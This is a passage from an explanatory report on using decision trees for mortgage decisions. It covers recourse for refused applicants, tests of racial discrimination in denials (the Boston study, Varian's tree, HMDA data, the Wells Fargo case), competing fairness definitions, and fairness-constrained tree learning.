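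A more serious problem arises if the lender is stricter and refuses every group with a default rate above 3%, so that only leaf D qualifies. An applicant with a score of 655, a loan-to-value ratio of 88% and a debt-to-income ratio of 48% falls in leaf B. Her path contains the same two questions, about her score and her loan-to-value ratio.

| What she changes | New leaf | Default rate | Decision |
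|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | 5% | refuse |
| Loan-to-value ratio falls to 80% | B | 5% | refuse |
| Credit score rises to 660 | C | 4% | refuse |
| Debt-to-income ratio falls to 45% | B | 5% | refuse |
| Score rises to 660 and debt-to-income ratio falls to 45% | D | 1.4% | approve |

A notice based on her path would name the loan-to-value ratio, although she would be refused whatever the size of her down payment. It would leave out her debts, which she has to reduce. If she raised her score by five points and applied again, she would get a second refusal for a reason nobody had mentioned the first time.

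The lender could easily fix part of the problem by removing the loan-to-value question from the branch for scores below 660, or by leaving it out of the notice. At a 3% limit, the lender refuses everyone on that branch, so the question doesn't affect any decision. But the tree's structure puts the debt question on the other branch. To tell the applicant about it, the lender has to work out what would lead to an approval as well as the reasons for the refusal.

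### Finding the nearest approval

With a small tree, a lender can work out in a few minutes what a refused applicant would need to change to be approved. The lender lists the approved leaves and notes which of their conditions the applicant fails. With a 10% limit, the tree has three approved leaves. The woman with a credit score of 640 could reach leaf B with $12,000 more for her down payment, or leaf D with 20 more points on her score. Leaf C would also get her approved, but it requires the extra points and more debt, so no lender should suggest it.

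Which of the first two is nearer depends on her circumstances. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) measures the effort of a change by how many percentile points it moves someone relative to other people. Going from the 94th to the 80th percentile of loan-to-value ratios would count as 14 points. If a change involves several features, only the largest move counts.

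Their program uses a small tree to sort the people refused by a model of any kind, and gives everyone in a leaf the same change to make, such as raising income by $5,000 and borrowing $20,000 less. Changes that take little effort tend to fail to reverse the refusal for more people, so the program finds every tree that no other tree beats on both effort and failures, and the user picks one. Users can exclude features that people can't change. In a test, the researchers used the method to detect a known bias between men and women in a dataset on incomes.

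These summaries are better suited to an examiner than to an applicant. If a leaf's advice works for 90% of the people in it, the other 10% would follow it and still be refused. Following the advice may also change the model's decision without making the borrower any less likely to default. A lender that updates its model several times a year, as Fannie Mae does with DU, may have changed the rules by the time the applicant has saved the money.

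### Readable models or explained ones?

Many lenders prefer to keep a complex model and explain its decisions afterwards with a second method. The best-known opponent of this approach is Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist and co-author of Chen and colleagues' study. In a 2019 article, she argued that lenders and others making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read. An explanation that always agreed with the complex model would have to be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some people. She wrote, in a passage that Gadzinski and Castello quote, that explanations "are often not reliable, and can be misleading".

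The BBVA copies show how this can happen, and it may be worse in mortgage data, which are very unbalanced because defaults are rare. Lumadjeng and colleagues cite a 2024 credit scoring study that found two widely used explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, became less stable as the data grew more unbalanced.

Defenders of complex models can reply that some explanations come from the model itself rather than from a copy of it. SHAP takes the difference between an applicant's predicted risk and the average risk and divides it among the features, so that their shares add up exactly to the difference. The lender's notice can then list the features with the largest shares. The result depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with, but so does the result from an ordinary scorecard. The commentary on Regulation B lets a lender compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for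 either all applicants or those who only just passed.

Comparing a refused applicant with people who just passed can give a different reason for the refusal than comparing her with all applicants, even when the scorecard is completely readable. Suppose, in an invented example, that she scores 20 points for her down payment and 30 for her payment history. People who just passed averaged 25 and 45, so her bigger shortfall is in payment history. All applicants averaged 40 and 47, so against them her bigger shortfall is in down payment. A notice giving either reason would be acceptable.

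The stronger argument for complex models is accuracy, since a lender that ranks applicants better can turn away fewer people who would have repaid, as in the earlier example with six features. Most of those people would probably prefer the loan to a clear reason for refusal. Detailed reasons also cause problems for the lender. Wei and colleagues mention more appeals, leaks of personal or commercial information, and applicants who change their details just to satisfy the model.

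Rudin replies that readable models need not be much less accurate. That was true of Chen and colleagues' additive model but less so of their single tree. A tree is still the easiest of these models to check by hand. A scorecard has a further advantage for a lender that has to explain refusals. It counts every factor for every applicant, so her debts could not be missing from the first letter and then be the deciding factor in the second.

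## Can a tree show whether race affected past denials?

A denial tree describes lenders' decisions, so if race affected them, the tree may reflect it. The result is hard to interpret, because a tree can miss a real effect of race and can also show an apparent effect that comes only from missing information.

### The Boston study

By the early 1990s, HMDA data showed that lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. As the Boston Fed (2020) recounts, lenders replied that the data left out credit histories, debt burdens, loan-to-value ratios and other factors they considered.

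Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected the missing information for applications from 1990. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Tootell and colleagues, 1996) used it in a logistic regression that predicted denial from the applicant's finances, the property and race. Black and Hispanic applicants were still less likely to be approved than white applicants with similar finances and properties.

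An earlier working paper from the project, *Mortgage lending in Boston* (1992), found that lenders denied minority applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants. Minority applicants had heavier debts, higher loan-to-value ratios and weaker credit histories on average, and accounting for these and other differences reduced the ratio to about 1.6. If lenders denied 10% of white applicants, for example, they would deny 27% of minority applicants overall and 16% of minority applicants whose applications were similar to those of white applicants. The differences therefore explain about two thirds of the gap.

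Race made little difference for applicants with the best credentials. Munnell and colleagues found that minority applicants with unblemished credentials had a 97% chance of approval. But most applicants of any race had some flaw, and lenders had wide discretion over how much weight to give it.

Critics objected that the study had left out variables, used the wrong model, contained data errors and ignored racial differences in foreclosures. Browne and Tootell (1995), who co-wrote the study, replied in an article also called *Mortgage lending in Boston* that race still affected the chance of getting a mortgage after they accounted for the concerns of some of the strongest critics.

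### Varian's tree

In 2014 Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, re-analysed 2,380 of the Boston applications. He grew a conditional inference tree from 12 predictors, including whether the applicant was Black. This kind of tree chooses each split with a statistical test and stops when no feature passes.

The tree misclassified 228 applications (9.6%). A logistic regression misclassified 225 and a random forest 223, so the three methods were about equally accurate.

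The tree's first question was whether the applicant had been turned down for mortgage insurance, which explained much of the variation in denials. Race appeared only as the sixth question on one branch. That question applied to 317 applicants, 71 of them Black, who had insurance or did not need it, had a weak consumer credit record but no bad public record, and had a loan-to-value ratio of at most 95.3% and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 41.5%. Race also ranked second from the bottom among the features in the random forest.

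Varian then left race out, and the new tree misclassified exactly the same applications as the tree that included it. He found this noteworthy, but added that discrimination could have occurred elsewhere in the mortgage process, or that other features could be highly correlated with race.

Race appeared only among applicants with one clear flaw and an otherwise acceptable file, where a lender has the most discretion. This pattern fits the Boston economists' account.

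### Why the same errors don't settle it

The table gives an invented example of a denial tree with three leaves.

| Leaf | Black applicants | Denied | White applicants | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit record | 200 | 10 (5%) | 1,600 | 64 (4%) |
| Poor credit record | 100 | 35 (35%) | 200 | 30 (15%) |
| Insurer refused cover | 20 | 19 (95%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| All | 320 | 64 (20%) | 1,820 | 113 (6.2%) |

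The tree predicts approval in the first two leaves and denial in the third, and it misclassifies 141 of the 2,140 applicants. Suppose the tree also splits the second leaf by race. Lenders denied 35% of the Black applicants there and 15% of the white applicants, though both groups had the same kind of credit record. Both rates are below one half, so the tree still predicts approval for everyone in the leaf and makes the same 141 errors despite the difference in denial rates.

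Race changes a predicted label only if it moves a group's denial rate across one half. In the Boston example above, the adjusted denial rates were 16% and 10%, both far below that. Even if discrimination caused the whole gap, dropping race might not change a single predicted label. The error count misses differences that don't change a label, which is also why CART does not use it to choose splits.

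A better use of the tree is to compare denial rates within each leaf:

adjusted gap = sum over leaves of (share of Black applicants in the leaf) × (Black denial rate − white denial rate)

In the example, this gives 6.9 percentage points, half of the raw gap of 13.8 points. If lenders had denied Black applicants at the white rate in every leaf, they would have denied 42 of them instead of 64. These figures are only estimates, because a leaf can cover a wide range of applicants. If the Black applicants with poor credit records had worse records than the white applicants in the same leaf, credit rather than race would explain part of the remaining gap.

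The third leaf contributes nothing to the adjusted gap, because lenders denied 95% of both groups. But the insurer refused 6.3% of the Black applicants and 1.1% of the white ones. Even if race influenced those refusals, the tree uses them as neutral facts about the applicants. At the white rate, the insurer would have refused three or four Black applicants instead of 20, and lenders would probably have approved most of the other 16 or 17.

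Varian's first split raises this problem, as does any regression that includes insurance refusals. A researcher testing whether the lender treated applicants equally, given the insurer's decision, should keep the insurance variable, but one testing whether the whole process was fair should examine the insurer's decisions as well as the lender's. Simply dropping the variable could overstate the role of race if the insurer had good reasons for its refusals.

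Other features can also stand in for race. If Black applicants more often have weak credit records, a split on credit record captures some of the effect of race, and the tree may hardly change when race is removed. Feldman and Gross's warning against reading too much into where a feature appears also applies here.

### What HMDA data omit

Correlation can also make race appear to explain denials that it did not cause. This happens when lenders used a fact that is related to race but missing from the data.

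Most researchers don't have the Boston study's extra information. Since 2018, the public HMDA records have included debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, but credit scores appear only in a confidential version. Neither version covers prior bankruptcies or how promptly an applicant answered the lender's questions, according to *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending*, by Chernin, Oka and Oswald (2025) of Cornerstone Research, an economic consulting firm.

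One study compared Black and white denial rates at ten large lenders, chosen at random from the 168 with at least 10,000 applications in 2024. It made the comparison three times for each lender, first with no adjustment, then adjusting for the debt-to-income ratio, then adding loan-to-value ratio, income and other public features. The gap shrank on average, though by very different amounts at different lenders. Even the fullest model explained no more than 56% of the variation in any lender's decisions. The study also cites a 2022 analysis of 9 million applications that used the confidential records and explained 39.8% of the variation.

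A low figure does not by itself mean that the estimated effect of race is wrong. If underwriters' moods caused the unexplained part, they would add noise without favouring either group. The estimate is biased only if the missing facts differ by race, as in the consultants' example of a lender that refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy.

*The Case of Missing Mortgages*, a draft paper by Dimova, an economist at HUD, adjusts for credit scores and both ratios in data from 2018 to 2023. Black and Native American applicants were still the most likely to be denied, followed by Hispanic applicants. Dimova thinks missing information about employment and financial history may explain some of the gap.

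### Trees and forests built on HMDA data

Hodges, Connell and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning, Feature Selection and Model Bias with Home Mortgage Loan Classification*, sampled 10,000 HMDA records from each year between 2007 and 2017. Their decision tree had an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 83.0%, compared with 84.6% for a random forest and about 89% for a neural network. The printed tree has four levels and splits on income at the top and on the applicant's race and the co-applicant's sex further down. The researchers treat this as a sign of potential bias.

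The tree is weak evidence of whether race affected past denials. Its features don't include credit score, debt-to-income ratio or loan-to-value ratio, so race may be a proxy for any of them. Varian's tree had measures of all three, and race appeared only at the sixth question. How high race appears in a tree depends on which other features are included as well as on how lenders made their decisions.

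Hodges and colleagues also counted an application as denied when the lender approved it but the applicant turned down the loan, so their tree doesn't predict only lenders' decisions. Two of their features, the type of company that bought the loan and the loan's interest-rate premium, normally exist only for loans that a lender made, so they partly reveal the outcome.

Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2022), in *AI and Housing Discrimination*, applied a causal forest to 2,861,627 applications from 2019. A causal forest is an ensemble of trees that estimates how much a feature changes the outcome for otherwise similar people. They estimated that Black applicants' chance of approval was about 4 percentage points lower than that of other applicants.

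A second method, a weighted logistic regression, gave a coefficient of −0.452. If that is in log-odds, as is usual for such models, the odds of approval were about 36% lower, enough to reduce a 40% chance of approval to about 30%. The two results may still be compatible, because lower odds barely change the chance of approval for applicants who are almost certain to be approved or denied.

Both results count as effects of race only if the data include everything else that matters, but the public file has no credit scores. The researchers ran the same methods on six other features and found no significant effects. This is a reasonable check that the methods don't find an effect everywhere, but it doesn't show how much of the racial gap credit scores would explain.

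Only 38% of the applications in the file were approved, compared with nearly 93% in the 2018 HMDA data that Wei and colleagues used, so the cleaning probably removed most of the approved applications. If it removed them at different rates for different races, the estimates could be too high or too low.

### How a model can widen a gap

Zou and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression on these decisions. Lenders had approved 18.1% of Black applicants and 39.6% of everyone else, a ratio of 0.46. The model approved 11.1% and 33.7%, a ratio of 0.33. They conclude that the model amplified the bias in the data.

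A wider gap like this can arise even if race played no part in the original decisions. Suppose lenders approve 70% of strong applications and 20% of weak ones, whatever the applicant's race. If 20% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants have strong applications, lenders approve 30% of Black applicants and 45% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.67. A model that approves any applicant with a better than even chance of approval by lenders will approve every strong application and no weak ones. Its approval rates are then 20% and 50%, a ratio of 0.40.

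The cutoff at one half hides a racial gap in the earlier example and widens one here. A lender that let such a model decide would produce the wider gap, so the warning about automation is sound. But the wider gap is not evidence that race affected the lenders' past decisions.

Zou and Khern-am-nuai then forced the model to approve both groups at similar rates. Approvals of Black applicants rose from 10.7% to 28.4% in the test data, and accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.4%. Wrong approvals, meaning approvals of applications the lender denied in 2019, rose from 4,551 to 21,039. The researchers regard this as a large cost to the lender, but a denial doesn't show whether the loan would have lost money.

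Lee and Floridi (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending*, propose judging fairness by comparing the available decision methods with each other instead of testing each against an absolute mathematical condition. They applied their approach to HMDA data from 2011. A lender could compare Zou and Khern-am-nuai's two models this way to decide whether a 17.7-point higher approval rate for Black applicants is worth 2.8 points less agreement with past decisions. The comparison makes the choice of values explicit, but it doesn't help to find out whether race affected past denials.

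### What a denial gap proved in court

In 2022 several borrowers sued Wells Fargo for racial discrimination in mortgage lending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation*, more suits followed after Bloomberg reported that the bank had approved 47% of Black applicants' refinancing applications in 2020, while other lenders had approved 71%.

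In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Class Certification* (5 August 2025), Judge James Donato refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of at least 119,100 minority applicants. A class action needs a common question whose answer would resolve a central issue for every member at once. Here the question was why the bank had denied each application.

The plaintiffs' expert used a regression to adjust for key underwriting factors and still found a statistically significant difference in approval rates. The bank's expert did not substantially dispute this, but said that only a review of individual files could show whether the bank had denied people wrongly.

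The judge held that the plaintiffs had no evidence, for the class as a whole, of what had caused the gap. The law requires "robust causality", meaning proof that a specific policy rather than some other factor produced the difference. The plaintiffs blamed the bank's underwriting system, but one part of it contained 14,000 rules and more than 1,300 data attributes, and human underwriters made the final decisions. The plaintiffs did not show how the system had led to more denials of minority applicants.

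The order left the named plaintiffs to pursue their claims individually without deciding whether Wells Fargo had discriminated, and the Clearinghouse still lists the case as ongoing. In May 2026 another judge approved a $110 million settlement of a separate shareholder suit over the bank's hiring and lending, according to Bloomberg Government's *Wells Fargo’s $110 Million Discrimination Settlement is Approved* (2026). That settlement also does not establish why the bank denied any application.

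A tree grown from the bank's decisions would probably have faced the same objection as the regression, since it too describes a pattern in the outcomes. Testing the bank's own scoring models would have been more direct. These were scorecards that fit on two or three sheets of paper, and according to the plaintiffs, the bank had identified three possible proxies for race in them: serious negative marks, the average age of credit accounts and recent credit inquiries. An expert could have rescored the applicants, leaving out each feature in turn, and counted how many moved to a better risk class. That would have linked part of the gap to a particular rule, but the expert would still have had to show that the underwriters' decisions followed the scores.

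## How do default trees affect racial and income groups?

In a hypothetical example, a leaf of a default tree holds 1,000 past borrowers, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. In group A, 56 borrowers defaulted (7%), and in group B, 6 did (3%). The leaf's overall default rate is 6.2%, so a lender with a 5% limit on that rate refuses every new applicant who falls into the leaf, including those from group B, even though group B's own rate is below the limit.

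If the mix is reversed, with 200 borrowers from group A and 800 from group B at the same two rates, the leaf's default rate drops to 3.8% and the lender approves everyone. Group A's applicants now get loans that lose the lender money on average, and about 14 of every 200 will default. Each borrower's risk is the same in both cases, but the larger group mostly determines the rate that the lender applies to both groups.

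Giving each group its own leaf would fit these rates better, but it would be a crude way to judge people, legal issues aside. Suppose default depends on savings, and borrowers with little saved default at 10% and the rest at 2%. In the original leaf, 500 of the 800 people in group A have little saved, compared with 25 of the 200 in group B, which produces the 7% and 3% rates. A lender that splits the leaf by savings can approve 475 people with a 2% risk, including 300 from group A whom it would have refused if it had split by group.

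Unequal outcomes like these can have three causes. If the loan files recorded savings but the tree stopped before splitting on them, the cause is the model's form. If the files left savings out, or recorded them less accurately for one group, the cause is the quality of the data. The third cause is a difference in default risk. Even a tree that splits on savings approves only 37.5% of group A in this leaf and 87.5% of group B, because more people in group A would default. This doesn't mean that group membership makes people default, and past discrimination in pay or housing may be the reason group A has less saved.

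### Three meanings of equal treatment

People who call a lending model fair or unfair usually have one of these standards in mind:

- Equal calibration: applicants with the same predicted risk default at the same rate, whichever group they belong to.
- Equal error rates: the lender refuses the same share of each group's good borrowers and approves the same share of each group's defaulters.
- Equal approval rates: the lender approves the same share of each group's applicants.

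These standards conflict when default rates differ between groups. For example, a tree might sort 1,000 applicants from each group into two leaves, with default rates of 2% and 10% regardless of group. The lender refuses everyone in the 10% leaf.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the 2% leaf | 500 | 900 |
| Applicants in the 10% leaf | 500 | 100 |
| Overall default rate | 6.0% | 2.8% |
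| Approval rate | 50% | 90% |
| Good borrowers refused | 450 of 940 (48%) | 90 of 972 (9%) |
| Defaulters approved | 10 of 60 (17%) | 18 of 28 (64%) |

The tree is perfectly calibrated, and the lender treats everyone with the same predicted risk alike. Yet among applicants who would repay, the lender still refuses those from group A five times as often as those from group B.

The lender could close that gap by approving 403 of the 500 group A applicants in the risky leaf, chosen at random. It would then refuse 9% of the good borrowers in each group. Because nearly everyone repays, the share of good borrowers refused is close to the share of all applicants refused, so approval rates would almost match too.

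But the lender would now approve 84% of the group A applicants who would default and 64% of those in group B. It would also refuse a group B applicant with a 10% risk while approving most group A applicants with the same risk. The 5% limit assumes that a repaid loan earns $5,000 and a default costs $95,000. At those figures, the lender would lose about $2.0 million on the 403 extra loans and earn $4.2 million on the loans in the 2% leaf. About 40 of the extra borrowers would default, which would harm them too.

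A short formula shows that better design can't remove the conflict. Let p be a group's default rate, s the share of its defaulters whom the lender refuses, and r the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. Out of all the group's applicants, the lender refuses a share p × s who would default. For each of these, it also refuses (1 − r)/r people who would repay. Dividing by the share who repay, 1 − p, gives

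share of good borrowers refused = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r × s

If r and s are the same for both groups but p is not, the share of good borrowers refused must differ. With default rates of 6% and 2.8%, this share is 2.2 times as high in group A. The only exception is a model that rejects only people who would have defaulted. Elzayn and colleagues cite two 2017 papers that prove general versions of this result, one by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan and the other by Chouldechova.

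### Six measures of the American market

Elzayn and colleagues followed approved loans in the United States and found that 8.3% of Black borrowers, 5.5% of Hispanic borrowers, 2.3% of white borrowers and 1.8% of Asian borrowers defaulted within two years. They also applied six definitions of fairness to the same market, one of which has two parts. The table gives the results for Black compared with white applicants.

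| What the measure compares | Result |
|---|---|
| Denial rates | Higher for Black applicants in every state |
| Default rates among approved borrowers | Higher for Black borrowers by 2 to 13 points, depending on the year |
| Default rates among borrowers who barely got a loan | Higher for Black borrowers |
| Approval by every lender tried, among borrowers who repaid | 6 points less common for Black borrowers |
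| Approval by every lender tried, among borrowers who defaulted | About 15% for both groups |
| Denial rates for applicants with similar files | Higher for Black applicants, but the size varies more than sixfold with the method |
| Share of approvals compared with share of the lowest-risk applicants | Black applicants slightly over-represented among approvals |

The second row can't show whether lenders set different standards for different groups. Suppose a lender approves everyone in two leaves, with default rates of 1% and 4%. If 80% of group A's approved borrowers are in the 4% leaf but only 20% of group B's are, the two groups default at rates of 3.4% and 1.6%, even though the lender applied the same limit to everyone. A fairer test compares borrowers right at the limit, where the groups' default rates should be equal if the standard is the same.

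To find such borrowers, the researchers looked for people who had sent nearly identical applications to several lenders and received both an approval and a refusal. HMDA records don't identify applicants, so the researchers used a clustering program to group matching applications. Nobody can take out two first mortgages on one home, so a cluster that ends in two loans must include more than one person. From this check, they estimated that over 92% of their clusters each came from one person.

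Black borrowers at the margin of approval defaulted more often than white ones in all but one of the states with enough data. This does not fit the claim that lenders require Black applicants to have a lower risk of default. It could be explained by programmes that aim to approve more minority borrowers, lenders that consider more than default risk, or lenders whose models underestimate some borrowers' risk. Blattner and Nelson found a smaller difference among borrowers who had refinancing loans approved just before their banks' Community Reinvestment Act examinations. The marginal default rate was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, and the margins of error were several times larger than the gap.

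Among borrowers who went on to repay, by contrast, Black applicants were less likely to have been approved everywhere they applied. As the two-leaf tree showed, one limit for everyone can produce this pattern when default rates differ, so it doesn't prove that lenders used a stricter limit for Black applicants. The measure also covers only people who applied more than once and ended up with a loan, so it leaves out anyone whom every lender refused.

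States rank differently depending on the measure. States with wider racial gaps in denials also tended to have wider gaps in defaults, but to look better on the test of marginal borrowers. No state was among the ten best, or the ten worst, on all six measures.

Of this evidence, the researchers' own default model is the most similar to the worked leaf. They trained boosted trees on loans from 2014, using credit scores, loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios, income and other features but not race, then compared the model's predictions for 2017 loans with what happened to them. The model underestimated Black borrowers' risk relative to white borrowers', especially at higher predicted risks. A credit score alone was off by a similar amount.

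Black borrowers had a higher default rate than White borrowers, but White borrowers outnumbered them twelve to one in the matched loans, so most predicted rates mainly reflect White borrowers' defaults. Leaving race out of the model therefore lowered the predicted risk of Black applicants on average. A lender that refuses applicants in leaves above a risk limit would probably approve some Black applicants whom a model using race would reject. Black applicants with savings or steady jobs that the data omit would gain the most, because a model using race would raise their predicted risk based on their group's average.

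None of the six measures identifies a cause. The default model shows that its features miss something related to both race and default, but not whether that is income risk, family wealth or something else. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that Black Americans have systematically worse outcomes, but say they can't determine whether unfair decisions by lenders are responsible.

### Who gains from a more flexible model?

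Replacing a simple model with a more detailed one changes who looks risky. Splitting the 6.2% leaf by savings lowers the predicted risk of 475 people to 2% and raises that of the other 525 to 10%. The average stays at 6.2%, so a finer split can't make everyone look safer. Predicted risk falls for 37.5% of group A and 87.5% of group B. A lender that adjusted its interest rates to the new predictions would charge most of group A more and most of group B less.

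*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used data on American mortgages to compare traditional default models with machine learning models, including random forests. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In the paper's model of a competitive credit market, machine learning also widened the differences in interest rates between and within racial groups.

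They considered two ways this could happen. A flexible model can find real patterns that a simple one misses, such as the one the savings question captures. It can also combine permitted features to work out an applicant's race, which the researchers call triangulation. If the files left out savings, for instance, a flexible model might use loan size, location and mortgage type to identify likely members of group A, and then raise the predicted risk for the whole group, including the 300 people with savings. Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the change in their market model to flexibility rather than triangulation.

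Both kinds of model used the same records, so the change in predictions can be attributed to the model's form. The study has weaker evidence about why the flexible model raised predictions more for some groups. A higher prediction may reflect a real difference in risk or a feature that lenders record less reliably for one group, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The records also cover only loans that lenders had granted.

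A small tree gives the same predicted default risk to people whom a random forest would tell apart. If a lender replaced a forest with an eight-leaf tree, anyone whose forest prediction was above their leaf's average would look safer. Whether Black and Hispanic applicants would gain overall depends on how the tree split applicants. Researchers have studied group differences using boosted trees, random forests and logistic regressions, so there is no direct evidence about a single small tree.

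### When the data say less about some people

Differences in data quality can produce unequal decisions even if the groups are equally risky. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and in both groups half have a 2% risk of default and half have a 10% risk. The credit score classifies everyone in group B correctly but misclassifies a quarter of the safe applicants and a quarter of the risky applicants in group A. A lender that approves only high scores approves half of each group. But it refuses 125 of the 500 safe applicants in group A and none in group B. Group A's approved borrowers also default twice as often, at 4% instead of 2%, because 125 of the 500 are risky.

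Blattner and Nelson measured this kind of noise in a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, using credit records for 50 million consumers. The score had an AUC of 0.805 for minority mortgage applicants and 0.863 for others. Its AUC was 0.787 for applicants in the lowest quarter by income and 0.868 for the rest. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses, and used late payments on other debts in place of mortgage default.

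They then tested whether the model's form was responsible by training their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants. They tried training a separate model for each group, and they tried weighting the groups equally in the training data. The table shows the AUC for each version.

| Model | Non-minority applicants | Minority applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.049 |
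| Random forest | 0.879 | 0.833 | 0.046 |
| XGBoost | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost, separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

The flexible models improved results for both groups by about five points, so the gap between the groups did not change. This is consistent with the result of Fuster and colleagues, because a better model can rank each group's members more accurately and still raise predicted risk for more people in one group than in the other.

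Differences in credit records account for about half of the accuracy gap. Default predictions had an AUC of about 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts on their records, compared with 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were roughly twice as likely to have so few accounts. The researchers sorted applicants into nine types by the length of their records, their past defaults and whether they had a mortgage. Differences in the share of each group that fell into each type accounted for 46% of the gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income ones.

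Most of the remaining gap was among people with no past defaults. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files often omit, did not reduce this gap. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes, which would make their first default harder to predict from any record. They reached this explanation mostly by ruling out others, and they acknowledge that other data, such as bank transactions, might still help.

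The outcome measure is a weakness because only 42% of approved borrowers who fell 90 days behind on other debts also fell behind on their mortgage. If late payments on other debts predict mortgage default less accurately for one group, part of the gap could come from the measure. The gap was 2.5 points, less than half as large, for approved mortgages that the researchers could match to self-reported race, but they expected a smaller gap there because lenders had already screened these borrowers.

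Blattner and Nelson also estimated how much the noise affects lending, using a model of a mortgage lender that combines the credit score with all its other information. In the model, making minority applicants' scores as precise as everyone else's raised their approval rate from 37.4% to 45.4%, with real differences in risk held constant. This closed nearly half of the gap with other applicants, whose approval rate was 54.5%. These rates come from credit records, where an applicant who gave up looking for a loan counts as refused.

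More precise scores raised approvals of low-income applicants by less than one percentage point. They mainly helped the lender, which made fewer loans to people who were too risky but wrongly refused 8.6% of low-income applicants, up from 6.2%.

In the same model, when the lender had to decide on the credit score alone, the share of minority applicants it wrongly refused rose from 9.7% to 14.0%. For other applicants, the share rose only from 3.2% to 3.9%. A very short tree that uses little except the credit score could have a similar effect, because it would discard the information that partly makes up for a noisy score.

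### A different limit for lower-income areas

A lender could respond by accepting a higher predicted risk from applicants in some areas. For example, it might keep its 5% limit for most applicants but raise it to 7% for those from lower-income neighbourhoods. It would then lend to those applicants in the first worked leaf, which has a 6.2% default rate. If it earns $5,000 on a repaid loan and loses $95,000 on a default, it would lose an average of $1,200 on each of these loans.

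Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All*, tried this on a national sample of credit records from 2000 to 2021. They classed a neighbourhood as lower-income if its median income was under 80% of the surrounding area's median. They defined default as falling 90 days behind on any debt within two years, so the results cover credit cards and car loans as well as mortgages. They assumed that a lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, which makes lending profitable only when the chance of default is below 20%.

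With one cut-off for everyone, the lender approved 85% of good borrowers in lower-income areas and 91% of those elsewhere. Lowering the required score in lower-income areas closed this gap. On later records, the share of lower-income residents who got a loan and repaid it rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, while the share who got one and defaulted rose from 2.3% to 4.1%.

The researchers report that this cost the lender about 0.6% of its profit, but their other figures imply that profit should have risen. About 16% of the additional borrowers defaulted, and this lender breaks even at a 20% default rate. Good borrowers clearly gained, but the cost to the lender is uncertain from the published numbers.

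They also found that boosted trees with separate cut-offs earned slightly more than a logistic regression with a single cut-off, while closing a seven-point gap. A lender could therefore offset the cost of separate cut-offs by using a more accurate model. A lender that chose a small tree for its readability would probably have less accuracy with which to offset that cost.

Meursault and colleagues attribute the gap to scores that predict less well in lower-income areas, and both of their models had lower AUCs there. But lower-income residents also defaulted more often, and in the two-leaf example one limit produced a much wider gap without any noise. Their study shows how to offset the gap, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap comes from poor data and how much from real differences in risk.

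## Can a tree be made fairer, and what does the law allow?

Meursault and colleagues closed a gap in approvals by using a different cut-off in some areas. A lender can also keep one cut-off and change the tree, choosing questions that predict default almost as well but lead to fewer refusals in one group. American law treats these approaches differently, and part of that law changed in July 2026.

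### Building a limit into the search

CART has no good way to keep the gap between two groups below a limit, because it adds one question at a time and the gap depends on the finished tree. An optimal-tree program compares complete trees, so a lender can restrict it to trees whose gap is below the limit.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and the tree first splits them at a credit score of 660. On each branch, the program can then choose between two questions, and the lender approves applicants in the safer of the two resulting leaves. As before, a repaid loan earns $7,000 and a default costs $93,000. All the figures are invented.

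| Branch | Question | Group A approved | Group B approved | Defaults among approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 660 | Loan-to-value ratio | 160 | 120 | 14 | $0.56 million |
| Score below 660 | Cash reserves | 220 | 130 | 19 | $0.55 million |
| Score 660 or more | Debt-to-income ratio | 500 | 680 | 24 | $5.86 million |
| Score 660 or more | Years in current job | 550 | 690 | 29 | $5.78 million |

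Without a fairness limit, the program chooses the more profitable question on each branch. The tree earns $6.42 million and approves 66% of group A and 80% of group B, a gap of 14 points. If the lender limits the gap to 10 points, the program changes the question for low scorers to one about cash reserves. Approval rates become 72% and 81%, and profit falls by $10,000. With a limit of 5 points, the program changes both questions. Approval rates become 77% and 82%, and profit is $90,000, or 1.4%, lower than without a limit.

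With the limit, tree search can no longer solve each branch separately, which is what makes it fast. In the example, asking low scorers the loan-to-value question meets the 10-point limit if high scorers are asked about their job, but not if they are asked about their debts. So the program can't choose the best question for low scorers without taking the rest of the tree into account.

Van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović (2022) got around this in *Fair and Optimal Decision Trees* by calculating, for each unfinished tree, the smallest and largest gap that the finished tree could have. Their program drops an unfinished tree if no completion could meet the limit, or if another unfinished tree is sure to be at least as good. It was several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods, which often needed hours even for small datasets. It can also list the most accurate tree at every size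 of gap, so a lender can see how accuracy changes with the gap before choosing a tree.

*Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) instead describes the whole tree as a set of equations and inequalities, which a general-purpose optimiser solves. A fairness limit is then another inequality. The method is slower, but it lets the lender limit the gap between groups in approval rates, error rates, or both.

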